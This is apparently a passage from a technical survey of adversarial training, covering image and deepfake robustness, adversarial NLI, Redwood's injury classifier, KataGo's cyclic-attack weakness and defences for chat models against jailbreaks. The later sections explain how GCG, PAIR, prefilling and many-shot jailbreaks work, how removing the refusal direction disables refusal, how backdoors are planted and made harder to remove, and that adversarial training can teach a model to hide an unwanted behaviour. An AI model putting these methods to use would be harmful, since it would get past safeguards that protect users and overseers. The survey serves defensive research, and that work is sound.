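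Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarial pre-training improved transfer to twelve image datasets, even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy. For each new task, they used unaltered images to either train a new last layer on frozen features or fine-tune the whole network. The improvement was unexpected because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on new tasks, which is why developers usually choose the most accurate one. The table gives clean accuracy for half of the datasets.

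| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

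With full fine-tuning, the gains were mostly small. The robust networks were clearly better than ordinary ones on eight of the twelve datasets and about level on the other four. They also had an advantage in tuning, because the group chose the best training budget for each dataset, and ordinary networks have no such budget to choose. The group used separate runs to choose the budget and to measure the final results, so the gains aren't just the result of picking the luckiest runs.

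Among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on new tasks, as ordinary networks do. But at a given ImageNet accuracy, more robust features also help, and this benefit can outweigh the accuracy lost in adversarial training. With one network design, adversarial training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.08% to 97.27%. This result fits the account of Ilyas's group if many of the fragile patterns that a network gives up are useful on ImageNet but not elsewhere. Salman and colleagues regard the full explanation as an open problem.

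The best budget, measured in the $L_2$ norm, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. A robust network ignores changes smaller than its budget, which is harmful if two species of bird differ only in a small detail. This does less harm on CIFAR because the images are enlarged before they enter the network. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side turns each pixel into 49, which makes the $L_2$ distance between two images about seven times larger. When the group shrank the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, large budgets worked for those too.

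Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, independently reached the same main conclusion, using six target datasets and 14,400 fine-tuned networks. The advantage was largest for tasks with few training images and for datasets least like ImageNet, such as house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. The robust networks also learned faster, and they relied more on shapes and less on textures. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the robust network had 20.1% accuracy and the ordinary one had 11.4%.

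Both studies' CIFAR results are consistent with a best $L_2$ budget somewhere near 3, though they seem to disagree. Utrera and colleagues found that an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 worked better than one of 8/255. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, even the smaller budget allows an $L_2$ change of about 6, twice the best budget in Salman's study. Utrera's group got their best results overall with an $L_2$ budget of 3. The size of the budget may also explain why Shafahi's robust ImageNet network, trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 5 levels, was less accurate on CIFAR than the ordinary network.

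Neither study aimed to make the new model robust. Robustness disappeared quickly in Shafahi's experiments, so a developer who fine-tunes a robust network on unaltered images should assume that the network is no longer robust.

### Deepfake detectors when the model and data change

Robustness also has to carry over to data unlike the training set. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this on five networks that distinguish real faces from computer-altered ones. They trained each detector on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested it on both that dataset and Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. They made the adversarial examples with a budget of 9/255, using FGSM, PGD and FPBA, an attack designed for deepfake detectors that also alters an image's frequency patterns.

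For adversarial training, a fifth of the training images were adversarial examples, made in advance on undefended detectors. Some runs used examples from the same detector design and others used examples from all five designs, much as in ensemble adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over detectors and attacks, so lower is better. "Same model" means the attacker used an undefended detector of the same design.

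| Training examples | Same model, same data | Other model, same data | Same model, new data | Other model, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, five designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, five designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
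| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, adversarial training helped a lot, and training on examples from several designs helped most when the attacker used a different model. On the new dataset, most kinds of adversarial training made the detectors easier to fool. Only training with FPBA alone lowered the attack success rate in all four columns. The researchers suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the traces that particular attacks leave in particular data.

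Detailed results support this. After training on PGD examples, fewer than 1% of PGD examples fooled any of the detectors, but the weaker FGSM attack still fooled one of them 42.7% of the time. A network robust in Mądry's sense would resist both attacks.

The low figures for familiar data also overstate the security of these detectors, because the attacker never used the defended model's weights. Even the results in the "same model" column come from transfer attacks, and an adaptive attacker would probably do much better. The high figures for new data include images that the detectors would have got wrong without an attack, and the detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2 to begin with. However, adversarial training slightly improved their performance on that dataset's unaltered images, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain why it made the attacks more successful.

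## Training on attacks found by people and programs, 2017 to 2024

Serrano's deepfake detectors became robust to the attacks they had trained on, but often not to others. This problem is harder to avoid with text and games, which have no equivalent of limiting each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels. Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ by only two words but describe different events. A developer therefore can't alter a sentence slightly and assume that the correct answer stays the same.

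Gradients also help attackers less in text and Go than in images. Slightly changing an image's pixels produces another image, but a small step from a word's embedding usually ends at a point that matches no word. In Go, an attacker has to play legal moves. Attackers therefore have to search by repeatedly proposing a valid input and checking whether the model fails on it. For text, a person often has to confirm the correct answer as well, which makes each training example expensive.

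### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang attacked models trained on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. They left the question alone and added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that looks relevant but doesn't answer it:

1. A program replaces some words in the question with antonyms or with similar names and numbers. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
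2. It picks a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the real answer. The attacker tries the rest on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

The average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2, when one randomly chosen sentence was added.

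To see whether training would help, the pair used steps 1 to 3 to add a sentence to every training example and retrained one of the models. Its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on unaltered paragraphs barely changed. They then modified the attack, drawing the fake answers from a different list and putting the sentence at the start of the paragraph. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

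### Hard examples written in rounds

Jia and Liang made their training examples once, in advance, because running the full attack on the whole training set would have cost too much. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, instead alternated between attack and training. Their models read a passage and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid workers received a passage and one of these labels, and wrote statements to fit the label until the model got one wrong or they ran out of attempts. Other workers checked the successful statements. The researchers then trained a new model on the results and started the next round.

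The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test examples as its training data grew. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| With round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
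| With all three | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on the second round more than doubled accuracy on that round but did not improve it on the third. The scores below 33% overstate the models' weakness because each test set contains only statements that had fooled that round's models. More data alone does not explain the improvements. When Nie and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with the same number of adversarial ones, accuracy on the second round's development examples rose from 26.1% to 42.9%.

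The models also became somewhat harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the workers' statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second, though the switch to the stronger RoBERTa probably explains part of this. The third round is a fairer comparison with the second because it used RoBERTa again and included some similar Wikipedia passages. On those passages, the error rate fell to 6.9% and the average number of attempts rose from 6.4 to 7.4, but the median time per confirmed error stayed at about three minutes.

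### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied whether such training could make failures extremely rare. They were interested in future systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they chose a story-writing system that must never describe anyone being injured.

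The system receives three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and adds a fourth. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier rejects any that introduce a new injury or reveal that an existing one is worse than it seemed. Injuries include anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death. The system fails when the classifier accepts a sentence it should have rejected.

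The group first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that people had labelled. They then collected adversarial examples in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote excerpts by hand and could see the classifier's score, which is its estimated probability of an injury. They submitted an excerpt if it contained an injury but scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the group kept 12,514 versions that the classifier accepted. People labelled them again, since many no longer contained an injury.
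3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with the help of a new tool, which gave another 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, which were the most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements suggested by a language model, starting with the one that lowered the score most. The contractor made sure that the injury was still there after the change.

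After each stage, the group trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts to keep the total the same. Every classifier, including the baseline, also used a form of VAT that perturbs word embeddings.

For the final tests, they set a very low threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

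| Average time to find a failure | Baseline classifier | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. Most attacks on the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had repaired some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

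Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the baseline and final classifiers each missed two. The low threshold had already made failures on ordinary text rare, so even a test this large could not show whether the final classifier was better.

The contractors' later examples seemed milder. One that fooled the baseline classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand. In a small sample of those that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that someone's father had died. But the researchers could still find examples with direct injuries using the tool.

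Four months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

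Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The group had updated the classifier only once during the last stage, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The instructions also rewarded low scores rather than serious injuries, so most of the training examples were borderline cases. The method might have worked better with more frequent updates and better incentives, and Ziegler did not regard the project as proof that it can't work.

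He also thought the task poorly represented the danger that concerned the group. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would fix many such mistakes. Only a capable system could cause the catastrophes the group feared, because they would require skills such as hacking into a data centre.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human, so lack of ability can't explain its losses to an adversary that researchers trained in 2022. The adversary won 97% of their games, although amateurs could beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring. People easily learn to defend against this "cyclic attack".

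Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, considered Go a favourable place to look for a defence. The attacker has few legal moves at each turn, and a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary playing strength to become robust. They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack.
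- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer. This tested whether the network design caused the weakness, and involved no adversarial training.

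They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. An adversary could query the program's network without limit but could not see its weights. The table shows how often the adversaries won. The third column gives the amount of search the defended program did before each move. For KataGo, 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New adversary | Search steps | Adversary's win rate |
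|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

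The added positions stopped the original adversary completely, but new adversaries still won most of their games. One used a different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which it can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data, and the researchers then found another cyclic attack that beat the May version.

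The nine rounds gave better protection. After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against in over 95% of games if it searched enough. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, won most games when KataGo searched 512 steps but hardly any when it searched 4,096. The adversary whose training continued from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps.

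Most of these attacks look nearly the same to a human player. They differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person who can stop one can stop the others, but KataGo had to learn each version separately. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays mainly against itself rarely encounters strategies it would not choose.

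### Searching for jailbreaks during training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and a defence called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which runs an automatic search for jailbreaks as part of the training loop.

GCG is a search-based attack that appends a string of characters, often gibberish, to a harmful request. The string is meant to make the model begin its reply with a target phrase, such as "Sure, here is how". At each step, GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacements for parts of the string, tests them on the model, and keeps one that makes the target phrase more likely.

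For a model with seven billion weights, one attack took about 20 minutes on a leading AI chip. Making eight new attacks for each of 500 training steps would therefore have taken over 1,300 chip-hours. R2D2 avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them gradually, an idea its designers took from Shafahi's "free" training:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
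3. Update the model so that it refuses these attacks.
4. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh attacks.

If $f(t\,|\,x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with the text $t$, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-f(t_{\text{target}}\,|\,x)\big)\; -\;\log f(t_{\text{refusal}}\,|\,x)\; +\; L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The first term makes the target phrase less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful. The first term is 2.30 when the target phrase has a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. This training restricts what the model may say in reply to a harmful request, however the attacker words it, whereas adversarial training for images teaches the model to give similar answers to similar inputs.

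The run took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. That is still a lot of compute for 500 updates, because GCG has to run the model on every candidate replacement. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) offers an alternative that uses less compute and doesn't search over words.

The table compares attack success rates for R2D2 with those for Zephyr, a model built from the same base without safety training, and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on several rounds of attacks by people.

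| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the training attack | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt, a similar search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, which explores many rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

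R2D2 nearly stopped GCG and similar attacks but did little against fluent rewrites of the request. Llama 2 resisted human jailbreaks almost completely but failed against GCG about a third of the time. Each model was strongest against the kind of attack its developers had used in training, though the models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. The comparison with Zephyr also overstates R2D2's benefit, since any refusal training would have helped.

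R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of attack may be necessary for broader protection.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reported a similar outcome after applying R2D2 with a different training attack to three vulnerable small models. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, but PAIR and an attack based on persuasion still succeeded about 20% of the time. Crescendo, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, worked almost as well as before.

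### Covering attacks nobody has tried

For images, Mądry's group had evidence that training on PGD examples would also protect against other attacks within the same perturbation limit. Researchers have no comparable evidence for text or Go. A request with a gibberish suffix has little in common with a polite rewrite of that request, and a model can learn to refuse the first without learning to refuse the second.

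One response is to train on many more attacks. Tseng's group found that stopping any fixed attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, they used 18 times as much computation to train the adversaries as to train KataGo to resist them. Faster and more varied attack methods might therefore let a developer cover enough of the possible attacks, and developers of deployed AI agents have since used trained attackers for this purpose. The separately trained adversary rarely won when KataGo searched longer, which gives this approach some support, but the other adversary's 42% win rate shows that nine rounds were not enough.

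Passing a test against known attacks can be misleading. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that adversarial training can teach a model to hide an unwanted behaviour instead of removing it.

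## Perturbing the hidden states of language models, from 2024

R2D2 is slow because GCG has to search over words. The model's first layer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and later layers turn those numbers into others. An attacker can change any of these numbers gradually by following the gradient, as with the pixels of an image, so no search over words is needed.

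FreeLB, SMART and ALUM had already perturbed embeddings to improve accuracy. From 2024, researchers used this method to make chat models refuse harmful requests. They hoped that a model able to withstand changes no text could produce would also withstand jailbreaks written in ordinary text.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y$ ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, and takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply more likely:

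$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta^t)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

For the models with seven billion weights, $\varepsilon$ was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The model then trains on

$$-\tfrac12\log f(y\,|\,x+\delta)\; +\; \tfrac12\log f(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)\; -\; \log f(y_u\,|\,x_u).$$

As in R2D2's loss, the three terms encourage refusal, discourage the harmful reply and keep the model useful. The ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ in the last term made up seven-eighths of the data.

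To discourage the harmful reply, R2D2 instead used the term $-\log(1-f(\hat y))$, which is about 0.01 when the reply's probability is 0.01 and can hardly fall further. The logarithm in CAT's second term is $-4.6$ at that probability and can fall without limit, so the group almost switched it off below a threshold, usually $-5$. When the group tried R2D2's term, they found no setting that made a model both robust and somewhat useful.

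A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version $f_0$ and trains for a fixed gap:

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_0(y\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\,|\,x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, which means that the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Once the model reaches this target, the loss no longer pushes it towards refusing.

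An embedding attack takes 20 passes through the model, while R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570. Xhonneux's group counted 165.6 million passes for a full R2D2 training run, 234,000 for CAT (about 700 times fewer) and 552,960 for CAPO (about 300 times fewer). They assumed 2,000 R2D2 updates, but Mazeika's group described a run of 500, so the real difference is probably smaller.

The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

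| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
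| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

GCG's success rate fell sharply for every model, although none had trained on GCG prompts. Protection against PAIR's fluent rewrites was much less reliable, and CAT hardly helped Mistral against them. The gains came from perturbing the embeddings during training. When the group ran CAPO without the perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points.

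### Attacks on deeper layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation further into the network. Deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so they expected that some failures would be easier to trigger there than by searching for the right prompt. They used latent adversarial training (LAT), as Kumari's group had done with image networks. If $f$ now stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, the objective is

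$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Casper's group perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. The residual stream is the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the attack from producing activations unlike any the model normally has.

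This attack is untargeted, so the perturbation may simply make the model produce nonsense. In Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attack instead aims at a specific harmful reply $\tilde y_i$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

Training then teaches the model to give the safe reply $y_i$ despite this perturbation. Sheshadri's group used PGD with an $L_2$ budget and perturbed only the activations for the prompt. Spreading the attack over four layers worked better than using one, so they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own budget. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

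Sheshadri's group tried a range of perturbation budgets in each experiment and kept the best. Casper's group warn that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that results depend heavily on which layer is perturbed.

These are attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last row adds both embedding attacks and targeted LAT to refusal training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of LAT. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance.

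| Training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be lower than those in the table, because the automatic grader sometimes counted harmless replies as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke the trained model with prompts they found by hand.

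On Llama 2, their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. GCG can test many candidates in parallel, so counting passes exaggerates the practical saving.

### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary adversarial training has trouble removing one because the developer doesn't know the trigger and would have to find it by chance. Perturbing the model's hidden states might activate the behaviour without the trigger.

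Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B, each of which made the model give a nonsensical reply to a keyword, and then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples. In experiments with the same backdoors on two datasets, LAT removed them better than embedding attacks did on one dataset and worse on the other. With some settings, fine-tuning with either adversarial or random perturbations strengthened a backdoor. Hubinger's group had seen something similar with adversarial training.

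Targeted LAT did better. Sheshadri's group worked with backdoored models patterned after those of Hubinger's group, and assumed that the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it. Adding LAT to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, made DPO much better at removing the backdoors. They suggest that LAT solves the problem Hubinger's group had posed, but this is too strong as a general claim, since a developer may not know what behaviour to look for. Adding LAT also reduced DPO's benefit on ordinary prompts. One model's average reward on these prompts was 2.64 before training, 3.56 after DPO alone and 3.08 after DPO with LAT.

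The same group added LAT to three unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model. The models lost more of the unwanted knowledge and needed more examples to relearn it.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a newer defence on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning, describes how an attacker can make a backdoor harder to remove. The attacker trains the model so that the features behind the triggered behaviour are perpendicular to those behind the same behaviour without the trigger. Without this step, normal safety training can undo the backdoor.

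### Removing the refusal direction

Even a fast search takes several gradient steps per example. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, do without the search, because they already know a direction in which the model is vulnerable. They build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To compute it, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

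$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the request. With $\hat r$ as the same direction scaled to length 1, the attack replaces the activation's component along $\hat r$ with the average for harmless requests:

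$$h'(x) = h(x) - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h(x) + \bar r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and a harmful request has the activation $(3, 4)$. If harmless requests average 0.5 in the first coordinate, the attack changes the activation to $(0.5, 4)$. The model keeps the other information about the request but loses the clearest sign that it is harmful.

Yu's group found that real jailbreaks do much the same. They compared activations before and after four kinds of successful attack, including GCG, PAIR and prompts written by people. In all three models tested, the attacks moved the activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. They then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the refusal component at its usual value for harmful requests. This stopped nearly all of them without making the models' text worse, which is good evidence that the attacks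 work by suppressing this component.

The ReFAT training method recomputes the direction from a random sample of requests in each batch, removes it from the activations of harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to learn to recognise harm from other features.

### Harder and more varied attacks

Continuous training normally averages the loss over all the harmful examples in a batch, so a few that still fool the model can have little influence. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the attack and changes the weights given to the examples:

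$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/T}}.$$

This comes from minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a fixed KL divergence of equal weights. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest one gets 79% of the weight at $T = 1$ and 38% at $T = 10$. The better of two versions finds a new $T$ for every batch.

On Mistral 7B, combining WARDEN with CAPO lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, and combining it with CAT lowered the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. But WARDEN can only emphasise examples that the training attack has already found, so it doesn't guarantee protection against very different ones.

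In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the main weakness of earlier methods is a lack of variety. Targeted LAT keeps aiming at similar harmful replies, and ReFAT always removes one direction. Hu and colleagues' distribution-aware training (DAT, 2026) uses a diffusion-based language model to generate more varied prompts, but Chen's group says it still attacks them with a fixed harmful reply as the target.

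Their own attack has no target reply. It adds one of 64 vectors $v_k$, each of length 1 before scaling, to the activations at layer 10 and measures how far the activations at layer 20 move. Let $c_k$ be the average movement over eight harmful requests. The attack chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix whose columns are these movements:

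$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \big\|[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]\big\|_* = \max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\sum_i \sigma_i.$$

Two movements of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The attack's objective therefore increases as the movements become larger and more different from one another. A vector that pushed each request in a different direction would have a small average effect, so the objective is also higher when a vector's effects are consistent across requests.

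The search doesn't target harmful replies, but it finds them quickly. In one ten-step run, the share of harmful replies rose from 17% with random vectors to 72% after two steps. Different vectors led to role-play, code, other languages or direct compliance. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 vectors and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

The table compares the methods on three models. "Harm" is the average StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful the replies are, over seven attacks. "Refused" is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model turned down. Lower is better for both.

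| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, harm | Qwen2.5 7B, refused | Llama 3 8B, harm | Llama 3 8B, refused | Mistral 7B, harm | Mistral 7B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

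Much of target-free LAT's advantage came from resisting an attack that disguises requests as code. The earlier methods left that attack's score between 18.7 and 22.8, little better than with the original models, while target-free LAT lowered it to between 6.3 and 8.9. TAP, which searches through many rewrites of a prompt, remained the strongest attack on Qwen and Mistral, with scores above 11.

To check whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen with 512 vectors, with the 64 most dissimilar of those, and with a single targeted vector. Training with the 64 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with the single vector. The method adds fixed vectors to the activations, and the researchers acknowledge that real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways.

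### Why the protection carries over to text

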